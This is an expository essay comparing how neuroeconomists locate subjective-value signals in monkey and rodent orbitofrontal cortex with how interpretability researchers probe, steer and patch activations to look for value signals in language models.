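# Disanalogies between locating value in brains and in trained neural networks

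## How neuroeconomics finds value signals, and how the method carries over to networks

Neuroeconomics is the study of how brains make choices. Its central idea is that a chooser assigns a value to each option and picks the option with the highest value. This idea came from economics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science concerned with machines that learn by trial and error. Neuroeconomists then looked for that value in the brain. In 2006, two of them reported that the firing of some neurons in monkeys' frontal cortex varied with how much a drink was worth to the animal.

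Some researchers now look for value signals in trained neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, in much the same way. The method can be applied to networks because it needs only choices and a record of internal activity, and a network supplies both. But networks differ from brains in ways that affect what a value signal would be and whether one exists.

### From choices to values

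Experimenters look for value signals in brains in four steps. They first assume, as economists do, that a chooser behaves as if each option had a value. They then use the choices to infer each option's subjective value, which is how much it is worth to that particular chooser. Next, they record neural activity and look for cells whose firing tracks these values more closely than it tracks anything else in the task. Finally, they disturb that activity and check whether the choices change.

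The starting assumption is usually traced to Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 work on a gamble, as Hayden and Niv (2021) mention in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads; if that happens on toss $n$, the prize is $2^{n-1}$ dollars. Each possible ending adds $(1/2)^n \times 2^{n-1} = 1/2$ dollar to the average winnings, and the number of possible endings has no limit, so the average is infinite. Yet people refuse to pay even ten dollars to play. Bernoulli proposed that the worth of money grows more slowly than its amount, roughly as the logarithm. On that scale, ignoring what the player already owns, the gamble has an expected worth of $\sum_n (1/2)^n \ln 2^{n-1} = \ln 2$, the same as two dollars for certain.

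Economists mostly did not claim that people actually compute values. Milton Friedman, as Hayden and Niv recount, compared people making choices to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered Euclidean geometry but need not know any. Neuroeconomists, by contrast, assume by default that the brain does hold these values and compares them in a common currency, meaning a single internal scale for unlike options such as food, money and rest.

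*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) explains that a value function can describe someone's choices if and only if their preferences are transitive. A person who takes A over B, B over C and C over A would need values with $v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A)$, which no numbers satisfy. Transitive choices show only that some set of values would fit, not that the chooser used one, so experimenters also record and disturb the brain.

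### The juice experiment

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, a neurobiologist at Harvard Medical School, ran the 2006 experiment. Monkeys chose between two juices in amounts that varied from trial to trial. One juice appeared to the left of a central point and the other to the right, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes to one side. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets.

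The monkey's choices supply an exchange rate between the juices. Take an invented case. A monkey prefers grape juice to apple when the amounts are equal. It still takes one drop of grape over two drops of apple, but it takes five drops of apple over one of grape, and at three drops of apple it goes each way about half the time. That is its indifference point, and there the two offers have the same subjective value. One drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to this monkey on this day. If value grows in proportion to amount, an assumption that Padoa-Schioppa and Cai state openly, every offer now has a number in units of apple drops:

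| Offer | Usual choice | Value of grape offer | Value of apple offer | Value of chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 1 apple | grape | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 3 apple | either | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 grape or 5 apple | apple | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 grape or 5 apple | grape | 6 | 5 | 6 |

With these numbers, the experimenter can tell a value signal from a signal for something simpler. In the second row, the monkey sometimes gets one drop of grape and sometimes three drops of apple. The two drinks differ in taste and volume but have the same subjective value. A cell that tracks volume or flavour should therefore respond differently to them, while a cell that tracks value should respond the same way to both.

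Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three types of cell. The activity of offer value cells varied with the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the monkey chose it. The activity of chosen value cells varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. Chosen juice cells (originally called taste cells) had one level of activity when the monkey chose one juice and a different level when it chose the other, regardless of amount. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these variables explained the activity of the recorded population significantly better than many others tested, including the difference and the sum of the two values.

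Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that encoded the value of the apple juice offer did so whether the juice appeared on the left or the right, and the direction of the eye movement did not affect the chosen value cells either. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that this confirmed earlier observations in the region, but it distinguished the orbitofrontal cortex from other areas where value signals do depend on place or movement. *The utility of goods or actions* (Petracca, 2022) contrasts the result with a 1999 study by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher, who had found reward-related signals in a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct the eyes. Those signals were tied to eye movements towards particular places, so they could be interpreted as the value of an action. In the orbitofrontal cortex, the signal seemed to be tied to the juice itself. Harvard's announcement, *Attention shoppers* (2006),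 accordingly described neurons that assign values to different goods on a common scale.

A later version of the task in mice gives real figures for the exchange rate. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, let thirsty-looking choices of this sort play out between water and sugar water. An odour told the mouse which liquid was on offer at each of two spouts, the strength of the odour told it how much, and the mouse licked the spout it wanted. For each session they fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the choices. One way to write such a curve is

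$$P(\text{choose } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[\ln(q_B/q_A) - \ln \rho]}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the amounts of the preferred and the less preferred liquid. The chance of choosing B is exactly one half when $q_B/q_A = \rho$, so $\rho$ is the relative value: how many units of B it takes to match one of A. The steepness $\eta$ measures how consistent the animal is. In one session the mouse was roughly indifferent between one unit of A and two of B, and the fit put $\rho$ at 2.2. Over 335 sessions with 19 mice the average was 2.39, with wide variation between animals and between days. To make sure that the mice were not just avoiding faint smells, the researchers trained two of them with the code reversed, so that a weak odour meant a large drink. Those two behaved like the rest.

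Choosing between juices is a narrow test of a common currency because both options are drinks. Later experiments tested other trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe work in which monkeys weighed the amount of juice against a delay or physical effort, and the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the combined value. In a study by Karli Watson and Michael Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the activity of these neurons tracked that trade-off too.

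### Disturbing the activity

A cell can track value without contributing to the choice. The brain also uses value in learning and in directing attention, and an electrode recording would look the same whether the signal served those purposes or the choice.

Kuwabara and colleagues therefore silenced the lateral orbital area, the part of the mouse brain that corresponds to the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex. On randomly selected trials, they shone light on inhibitory cells that carried a light-sensitive channel. In all seven mice, the relative value of the two liquids varied far more than usual from session to session, and the choice curve became shallower, meaning the mice chose less consistently. The same light had no appreciable effect in three mice without the channel. The area is evidently necessary for normal choice in this task. But silencing a region removes all its functions at once,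 and one would expect damage to many kinds of decision machinery to make choices erratic.

Electrical stimulation allows a more precise prediction. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed current through the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys. A low current raised the subjective value of individual offers and biased choices in a predictable way. A high current disrupted both the computation and the comparison of values, and made choices more variable. The low-current result is stronger evidence for the value hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicts the direction in which choices shift. Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis dates the demonstration of a causal role to this experiment, although in 2011 he and Cai had already interpreted the effects of brain lesions as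 evidence of such a role. Hayden and Niv doubt that the signals are values in the full sense.

### Subjective value, state value and utility

Reinforcement learning has its own quantity by the name of value, and it is easy to confuse with the worth of a glass of juice. An agent in this framework finds itself in some situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, the score that drives its learning. Its policy is the rule, learned or fixed, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) gives the usual definition of the return, the sum of rewards from time $t$ onwards with later rewards counting for less:

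$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now contributes 0.81. State value is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect from a situation $s$, given how it acts:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The superscript $\pi$ stands for the policy. It matters because the same chess position has a higher state value for a player who can see the winning move than for one who cannot.

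Agents usually have to learn state values from experience, and they do it by means of the prediction error, the gap between the value just obtained or now expected and the value expected a moment before. It also goes by the name of temporal-difference or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

(Some texts write the reward for the step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ as $r_{t+1}$.) Suppose an agent expects 0.5 from its present situation, receives no reward, and lands in a situation from which it expects 0.8. The prediction error is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.22$, which is positive because things have turned out better than expected, even though no reward has come yet.

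Many agents have two parts, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates their value. Both learn from $\delta_t$. The critic adds a fraction of $\delta_t$ to its old estimate, and the actor makes the action it has just taken more probable if $\delta_t$ is positive and less probable if it is negative (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic in the example would move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.522. In a neural network, the critic is often a value head, an output that developers train to predict state value, separate from the output that picks actions. These formulas don't require the agent to use the critic's estimate when it picks an action. Hayden and Niv also point out that some algorithms learn a policy without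 computing values at all.

Hayden and Niv also say that the quantity neuroeconomists measure, the subjective value of a single item, corresponds to the reward $r$ and not to $V$. One drop of grape juice may be worth 3 to the monkey. The state value of sitting in front of a machine that will deliver such drops all afternoon is much larger, and it falls as the afternoon goes on, even if each drop is still worth 3. The brain appears to carry both kinds of signal. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, reviews evidence that dopamine neurons broadcast a prediction error and that other neurons encode the value of objects and choices.

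Utility is an assignment of numbers to outcomes that reproduces a chooser's preferences. If someone prefers a holiday to a dinner and a dinner to a walk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Choices between gambles narrow the possibilities. If the person is indifferent between the dinner for certain and an even chance of the holiday or the walk, standard expected utility theory places the dinner's utility exactly halfway between the other two, and only the zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary. For economists, utility summarises choices and need not exist anywhere, but many neuroeconomists treat it as a physical quantity. Schultz treats utility as the formal, mathematical version of subjective value and holds that dopamine responses code errors in predicting it. Petracca reports that most of the field agrees that the brain computes some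 notion of utility.

So a search for value in a network could succeed in three different ways. It could find state value, which is an estimate of how well things will go. It could find a number for how much the system favours one option over another, which is closer to what the juice experiment found. Or it could show that the system's choices fit a utility function, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

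### The same steps in a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new lists. These intermediate numbers, called activations, are the network's closest equivalent to firing rates. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's internal settings, called weights, until it predicts a large body of text well. This produces a base model. Post-training, often by reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner.

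Researchers mainly use three tools to look for a quantity inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to estimate the quantity from the activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat{y}$ is the estimate. Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction $v$ to the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and seeing how behaviour changes as $\alpha$ grows. Ablation means removing or zeroing part of the activity to see what fails. Each tool has a counterpart in the monkey and mouse experiments.

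| Step | In an animal | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Assume values | Choices behave as if juices had values | Answers behave as if outcomes or tasks had values |
| Infer them | Offer pairs of juices, find the indifference point | Offer pairs of options in text, fit a number to each |
| Find a correlate | Compare firing rates with the inferred values | Train a probe to read the inferred values from activations |
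| Disturb it | Stimulate with a low current, or silence the region | Steer along the direction, or ablate it |

The controls carry over too, and they matter as much as the steps. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad swapped the sides on which the juices appeared. With a language model, one swaps the order of the options in the prompt to check whether the model merely favours the first. The mice that received light but lacked the light-sensitive channel correspond to steering by the same amount in a random direction, which should leave preferences unchanged if the effect is specific to the chosen direction. To test for a common currency, one would train the probe on one kind of option, such as sums of money, and test it on a very different kind, such as tasks the model might take on.

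People's general preferences are a much worse confound in language models than in monkeys, because the models' training text is full of people saying what is good, expensive, disgusting or worth having. A probe may therefore pick up how much people in general like a thing, which is information about the thing, like its colour or weight. An evaluative representation would have to encode how good the thing is to the system itself, and a probe's accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Steering helps if it changes the model's own choices without changing its descriptions of what other people like.

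Such searches have found candidate signals inside language models, both for expected success and for preference. How much these signals have in common with the monkey's neurons depends on four differences between brains and networks. First, researchers can record and alter a network completely. Second, a language model has no inborn reward circuit. Third, some reinforcement-learning agents have a value output that their designers built in and labelled. Fourth, a pretrained model can write in the voice of almost anyone, so it may have no single utility to find.

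## How secure the finding is in brains

Comparing a network with brains cannot make a value signal in the network more credible than the one in brains. The strongest evidence that brains use such a signal to choose comes from the low-current stimulation experiment in monkeys.

### What stimulation did to monkeys' choices

This kind of experiment is modelled on research on vision. In the brain area that handles visual motion, neighbouring neurons respond most strongly to the same direction, so a weak current through an electrode makes a monkey more likely to report motion in that direction. In the orbitofrontal cortex, however, cells for grape juice are mixed with cells for apple juice, so a current excites both and one would expect the two effects to cancel.

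Ballesta and colleagues got round this in their 2020 experiments with a property called range adaptation. An offer value cell spreads its firing rates over whatever range of values its juice takes in that session. If grape offers are worth anything from 0 to 12 apple drops, and apple offers anything from 0 to 4, then one extra spike stands for three times as much value in a grape cell as in an apple cell. A weak current should therefore raise the value of both juices, but raise it more for the juice with the wider range. The predicted change in the relative value $\rho$ is

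$$\delta\rho = \frac{\delta r}{\Delta r} \cdot \frac{\Delta V_A - \Delta V_B}{u_B}$$

where $\delta r$ is the extra firing, $\Delta r$ is the cells' full range of firing rates, $\Delta V_A$ and $\Delta V_B$ are the two ranges of value, and $u_B$ is the value of one unit of juice B. Suppose that the current adds 5% of the firing range, and that a drop of grape is normally worth three of apple. Grape then gains 0.6 and apple 0.2, so the relative value rises from 3 to 3.4. If the experimenters offer less grape and more apple, so that the ranges are 6 and 20, the same current should lower it to 2.3.

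The researchers tested the prediction in two monkeys over 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. Both offers appeared on the screen for one second, and on roughly half of the trials the researchers applied a 50-microamp current for that whole second. The relative value shifted as predicted in both animals, and across sessions the shift correlated with the difference in ranges (r of at least 0.34). In 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions, the researchers kept the juices and the electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer, and the bias tended to follow the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster under stimulation, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

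This result is hard to explain without something like value. The monkeys' choice curves stayed as steep as before, whereas a current that merely confused them would have flattened the curves. The bias was, if anything, stronger in 31 sessions where the monkeys had split their choices almost evenly, which counts against the idea that the current made them fall back on the juice they usually picked. The effect is modest, though. A correlation of 0.34 leaves most of the variation between sessions unexplained, and Ballesta and colleagues expected some noise because the current may not work equally well every time.

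In a separate experiment with high currents, the two offers appeared one after the other, for half a second each, and the researchers applied 100 µA or more during one of them. This instead biased the monkeys' choices towards the other juice, as if the current had interfered with valuing the one on the screen. The current also made their choices more variable, but only when applied during the second offer, which is when a monkey can first compare the two.

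A current that strong may also reach nerve fibres passing nearby, so the extra variability could have come from another region. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore tested weaker currents of 5 to 15 µA in 91 further sessions. Choices again became more variable only when the current was applied during the second offer, and this time the current did not bias them toward either juice.

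| Current | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | More variable if applied during the second offer |
| 25 µA | Weak shift towards the juice with the wider range of values |
| 50 µA | Clear shift towards the juice with the wider range, and a shift away from the juice on the screen |
| 100 µA or more | Larger shift away from the juice on the screen; more variable if applied during the second offer |

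Variability rose at the lowest and highest currents but not in between, which is odd. The researchers speculate that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells and so upset the balance the comparison depends on. They thought of this explanation after seeing the data, so I put less weight on the 2022 result than on the range effect, whose direction they had predicted.

The range-effect experiment worked because firing rates are relative to the session. To work out an offer's value from a cell's firing rate, someone would also need to know the range of values that juice had in that session.

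### Conflicting results in rats and mice

In rodents the causal evidence is mixed. Kuwabara and colleagues found that silencing the lateral orbital area made mice choose erratically. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, likewise found that rats needed part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and a region of the striatum connected to it, to make economic decisions. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial part in rats and saw no change in their choices between goods. The silencing was strong enough to disrupt the same rats in a task where each reward takes more work than the last. The same group had earlier silenced the lateral part, also without effect.

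Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, designed a task to separate value's role in learning from its role in choice. A rat first picked one of two ports. This opened one of two further ports, the usual one for that choice 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. One of these further ports gave water with 80% probability and the other with 20%, and these odds swapped without warning. The rat therefore chose between the first pair of ports but learned about the second pair. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of the second pair, and only weakly tracked the value of the first. When the researchers silenced the area, the rats' behaviour changed in the same way as a computer model's did when value's role in learning was disrupted. Disrupting value's role in choice did not reproduce the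 change.

The rat result limits how far the monkey result extends. The clearest evidence that value signals drive choice comes from one laboratory and from choices between drinks, and a similar-looking signal in rats seems to be used for learning instead. But the rat result doesn't overturn the monkey result, because the rats had to keep learning as the odds changed, while a monkey that knows its juices has little left to learn. The orbitofrontal cortex may also differ between the species.

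### The case against value by default

Hayden and Niv accept that a brain can compute values when it needs to, but they doubt that it usually does. They use "value" to mean an item's worth in a common currency, which doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Hayden and Niv's first objection is that other things vary with value. A better offer attracts more attention, prompts more vigorous movement and causes more surprise. The identity of the offer also varies with its value. In a 2016 experiment by Rich and Wallis, monkeys saw pictures that stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, and a classifier could identify the amount on offer from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. Hayden and Niv point out that the classifier may have distinguished four different outcomes without any information about which was better.

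Experiments can separate a reward's identity from its value by changing how much an animal values the reward without changing the reward itself. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys drink until they had partly tired of some rewards. The monkeys' choices shifted away from those rewards, and the neurons' responses changed accordingly. Responses that encoded only identity would have stayed the same. Attention is harder to rule out, since a monkey may also attend less to a drink it has tired of.

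Another objection is that some neurons' responses to a reward depend on the alternatives. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the other option was better and strongly to the same reward when it was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal already contains the result of a comparison, so it cannot be what the brain compares. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, also found many neurons that encoded the difference in value once the second of two options appeared. But range adaptation is a weaker kind of dependence. As Ballesta and colleagues describe them, offer value cells adjust over a session to the range of values offered for the juice they encode, and do not switch with the rival offer on each trial. They could therefore still provide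 the values that the brain compares.

Hayden and Niv also stress that some cells fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to it. They suggest that a code for an option's identity could produce this pattern by chance. If a neuron had a random firing rate for each of three options, the six possible orderings would be equally likely, so one neuron in six would appear to rise with value and one in six to fall. But such a code should produce rising and falling cells in equal numbers, and Ballesta and colleagues put the ratio among offer value cells at roughly three to one. Mixed responses in single cells also don't rule out an orderly signal across many. *Reliable population code for subjective economic value from heterogeneous neuronal signals* reports that individual neurons in monkeys mostly failed to match the animal's choices, while the combined signal matched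 them well.

The argument from heuristics starts from behaviour. A heuristic is a shortcut that picks an option without working out what each is worth. Imagine someone who compares flats by rent, takes the cheaper one if the rents differ by more than 100 dollars, and otherwise takes the larger:

| Flat | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| Y | $1,080 | 60 m² |
| Z | $1,160 | 70 m² |

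This person takes Y over X and Z over Y, because the rents are close and the chosen flat is larger. But they take X over Z, because Z costs 160 dollars more. No set of values fits these choices, yet the rule behind them is easy to follow. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which people look up information this way, one attribute at a time across all the options, whereas a person computing values would finish with one option before moving to the next.

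A decision process of this kind can still contain something that resembles value. Hayden and Niv give the example of honeybees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but a scout usually checks only three or four, and not very accurately. It then signals to the other bees how good the site seemed, and scouts for different sites compete for followers until one site wins. A researcher recording these signals would find that they correlated with site quality, even though no bee had worked out any site's overall value.

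The most basic problem is circular reasoning. Researchers infer value from choice, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value. Even if some neurons track a monkey's preferences perfectly, showing that they encode value and not just preference would require a case where the two differ, and there is no measure of value apart from preference. Training people to attend to a snack, for instance, can make them choose it more often, but it is unclear whether they now value it more or choose it for some other reason. Different ways of asking people what things are worth also give different answers, and some psychologists conclude that people construct their preferences when someone asks.

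Stimulation experiments help with part of this problem. Offer value cells respond to a juice even when the monkey goes on to choose the other one, so they do not simply record the choice. Stimulating them also shifts choices in a direction experimenters can predict. A signal with those two properties does much of what value is supposed to do, even if nobody can prove that it represents worth in a deeper sense. But the experiments don't show that the brain uses the same signal for other kinds of choices.

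The brain seems to produce something like a value signal even when people aren't asked to judge value. The Paris Brain Institute's *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* (2020) describes recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 36 people with epilepsy. Researchers could decode how much these people liked various items even while the patients did a distracting task. This doesn't mean that the brain uses this signal in every choice.

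### Whether two small offers look like one large one

Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 millilitres of juice, shown together, should produce much the same activity as a single offer of 0.10. The combination must be new to the animal, so that it has not learned to treat the pair as a single item. If the neurons instead encode the identity of the offers, there is no reason to expect the activity to match. The test assumes only that the same total amount of juice is worth the same either way, so it still works if, as economists generally expect, a second helping is worth less than the first. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the test.

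Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, came close with pairs of snacks and household goods. Fourteen people said how much they would pay for single items and for bundles of two, under auction rules that made it best to answer honestly. Then, in a brain scanner, each person made more than 900 choices between a sum of money and either a single item or a bundle.

People valued bundles at less than the sum of their parts. A straight-line fit to the bids gave

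$$v_{ij} = 0.83 + 0.73\,v_i + 0.73\,v_j$$

so two items worth $5 each would fetch about $8.13 together. For two copies of the same item, the slopes fell to 0.61. This says nothing against a value signal in the brain, because a second snack may really be worth less to someone who already has one. The relevant question is whether brain activity tracks what the bundle is worth to that person, on the same scale as for single items.

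Cross and colleagues found only partial evidence that the brain values bundles and single items on a common scale. No region handled bundles alone, and in several frontal regions a decoder trained on single items could predict the values of bundles, and vice versa. But they scored the decoders by correlation, which ignores scale, so a decoder that put every bundle at half its true value would score as well as one that got them all right. When they examined the scale directly, they found that activity in three frontal regions rose less per dollar for bundles than for single items, so a $4 bundle and a $4 item did not produce the same activity. Since the two kinds of trial came in random order, the brain must have rescaled from one trial to the next.

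Cross and colleagues conclude that the code is general but not fixed, which is evidence against the strict common currency that Hayden and Niv describe. But a scanner measures blood flow in patches of tissue that each contain many neurons, so the result does not show what single cells do. Participants also never had to choose between an item and a bundle, and the brain may put the two on one scale when it has to compare them.

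### Sripada's defence of the common currency

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), Chandra Sripada, a psychiatrist and philosopher at the University of Michigan, argues that Hayden and Niv and other critics attack a simpler view than the one neuroscientists need to hold.

His main distinction is between value in economics and value as a mechanism. A utility function exists only for consistent preferences, but a mechanism in the brain can place options on a scale, pick the highest, and still produce inconsistent choices if noise or shifting attention affects where it places them.

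Sripada illustrates this with three job candidates. A has a good personality and a weak work ethic, B has the reverse, and people choose each about half the time. When S, who closely resembles A, joins them, B's share stays at about half, while A's falls to roughly a quarter because A and S split the support that A used to have. The odds of B over A go from even to two to one, although neither candidate has changed. A fixed utility function cannot easily account for this inconsistency, but a model that uses value throughout predicts it by assuming that people attend to one attribute at a time and add up the advantages as they go. B gains while they think about work ethic. A and S both gain while they think about personality, and chance decides which of them comes out ahead.

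He also distinguishes using value to choose between options, such as two juices, from using it to choose between systems and strategies for making that choice. Someone who uses a shortcut to choose a flat, for example, first had to choose that shortcut over a slower, more careful method. Sripada cites experiments in which people planned more carefully when accuracy paid better, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. Weighing the benefits of planning against the effort it takes would produce that pattern, but a simple habit of trying harder when the stakes are high would not.

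The first distinction answers the objection from inconsistent choices. The brain may have a value signal even if no utility function fits the animal's choices. But inconsistency is still a problem for experimenters, who depend on consistent choices to infer values. If attention and noise help to produce a monkey's choices, the values fitted to those choices may differ from the values in its brain, and a search for neurons that match the fitted values could miss the real signal.

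Sripada admits that the second distinction only partly answers the argument from heuristics, since a person who uses a heuristic does not choose directly by the value of the options. The value of a strategy is also a different quantity from the value of a flat, so finding one in the brain would not amount to finding the other. Hayden and Niv point out that animals might learn a policy without valuing options. Sripada replies that such learning still relies on value, but at an earlier stage.

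Neither distinction answers the objections about neurons. Sripada doesn't show that the cells encode value rather than attention, or explain why some fire less as value rises. He calls the evidence contested and treats the common currency as a claim to test one kind of decision at a time. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 systematic review, also lists as unresolved whether choices always require an integrated subjective value.

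### A code that may not be a line

Most searches for value in the brain assume that neural activity rises or falls steadily as value increases. A 2026 preprint, *A Neural Population Code for Value in Human Orbitofrontal Cortex*, instead proposes that each group of neurons responds most to a particular value and less to values on either side of it. The idea is borrowed from research on the senses. Some cells in the visual system, for example, respond most to lines at a particular angle.

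If three cells fire most at values of $1, $3 and $5 respectively, then as an offer rises from $1 to $5, the first fires steadily less, the third fires steadily more, and the second fires more and then less. An experimenter who looked for straight-line relationships would report one negative cell, one positive cell and one with no relation to value. Hayden and Niv counted this mixture against value coding, but the experimenter could identify the value well from the three cells together.

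Such a code can also carry uncertainty. Given a pattern of activity $r$, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible value $v$:

$$p(v \mid r) \propto p(r \mid v)\,p(v)$$

A narrow peak means the brain has a definite value for the item, and a broad one means it does not. The researchers fitted curves of this kind to brain scans of people judging how much things were worth to them, then decoded values from scans they had not used for fitting. When the decoded distribution was broad, people were less confident about the item's value and less consistent in their choices. A second preprint, *Probabilistic neural code supports metacognition in value-based decisions in the human brain*, reports a similar link between decoded uncertainty and the uncertainty people express.

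There is less evidence for curved responses in single neurons. It comes from a subset of cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, and Ballesta and colleagues based their successful prediction on cells whose firing rises almost in a straight line. Both kinds of cell may exist. Curved responses have also been reported for quantities other than value. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* describes curved responses to how likely an event is, alongside steady responses to how confident people are in their estimates.

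A code like this would be easy to misread for anyone looking for a single value line in a network. A linear probe could still succeed, because a weighted sum of many curved responses can come close to a straight line. But steering along the probe's direction might not work, because the activity follows a curve as value changes, and a push in a straight line soon leaves that curve. In the three-cell example, if the offer is worth $3 and the experimenter boosts the $5 cell, the $3 cell is still active, so the result may look more like uncertainty between $3 and $5 than like an offer of $5. A successful probe would therefore not show that value lies along the probe's direction, and a failed steering experiment would show only that it does not.

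## What complete access to a network allows, and what it leaves undecided

Experimenters who look for value in a brain can record only a small sample of its cells and disturb those cells only imprecisely. In a neural network, they can read and change every part. This lets them run some tests that nobody could run on an animal, but it doesn't settle whether a signal they find is value.

### How much researchers can record

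Most neuroscience datasets cover hundreds of cells over tens of minutes, as Jonas and Kording noted in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). Brain scanners cover the whole brain, but too coarsely to distinguish a cell for grape juice from a neighboring cell for apple juice.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger effort by 12 laboratories working together as the International Brain Laboratory. Mice turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen, and got water if they turned it the right way. The researchers inserted 699 electrode probes into 139 mice and covered 279 brain areas. They reported 621,733 neurons, but that count includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 clearly separate neurons, about 108 per probe. Most recordings used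 two probes at a time, so a typical session captured about 200 of these neurons together, out of roughly 70 million in the mouse brain.

The map therefore combines recordings from many animals. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* tests a way of inferring activity in unrecorded areas, using 20 of the map's sessions and eight brain areas. Each session covered three to seven of those areas. Probes are improving quickly. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes to record from 3,072 channels at once in mice, and decoded the animals' movements from more than 20 regions.

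A researcher can record every number that a language model computes if its weights are open, meaning that anyone can download them. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers per token from each layer to the next. A 500-token prompt therefore produces about 65 million numbers, not counting the activity inside each layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this almost the opposite of the usual situation in science. Researchers know every causal link in the network and can quickly make long chains of changes, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

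| | Animal brain | Network with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | A small sample of cells, or a blurred view of all of them | Every activation |
| Connections | Mostly unknown | Every weight |
| Repeating a trial | Never exact, because the animal tires, drinks and learns | Exact |
| Disturbing activity | Currents, drugs or light, usually acting on many cells | Any number, or any direction |
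| Starting again | One animal with one history | Any number of identical copies, which researchers can retrain |

To repeat a run exactly, a researcher has to fix the random choices, because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random. Tiny rounding differences on some hardware can also prevent exact repetition. Retraining a large model is expensive. Only a developer's staff, or people they admit, have this kind of access to a closed model.

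### Tests that become practical

The basic tool is activation patching. A researcher saves part of a model's activity on one prompt and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If moving one component's activity from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the component probably helps the model recall the city.

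Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave everything at right angles to it alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

$$h_B^{\text{new}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

In a search for value, $v$ would be the candidate value direction, and the prompts would differ only in how good the offer is. An electrode cannot be this selective, because its current excites whatever cells are nearby.

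Gradients show how sensitive a choice is to each activation. If the gradient for one activation is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.03. One calculation gives the gradient for every activation, whereas an experimenter with an animal would have to alter the cells one by one. Gradients are accurate only for small changes, but they can help check a probe. If the probe's direction is at right angles to the gradient of the model's choice, the probe has probably found something that doesn't affect the choice.

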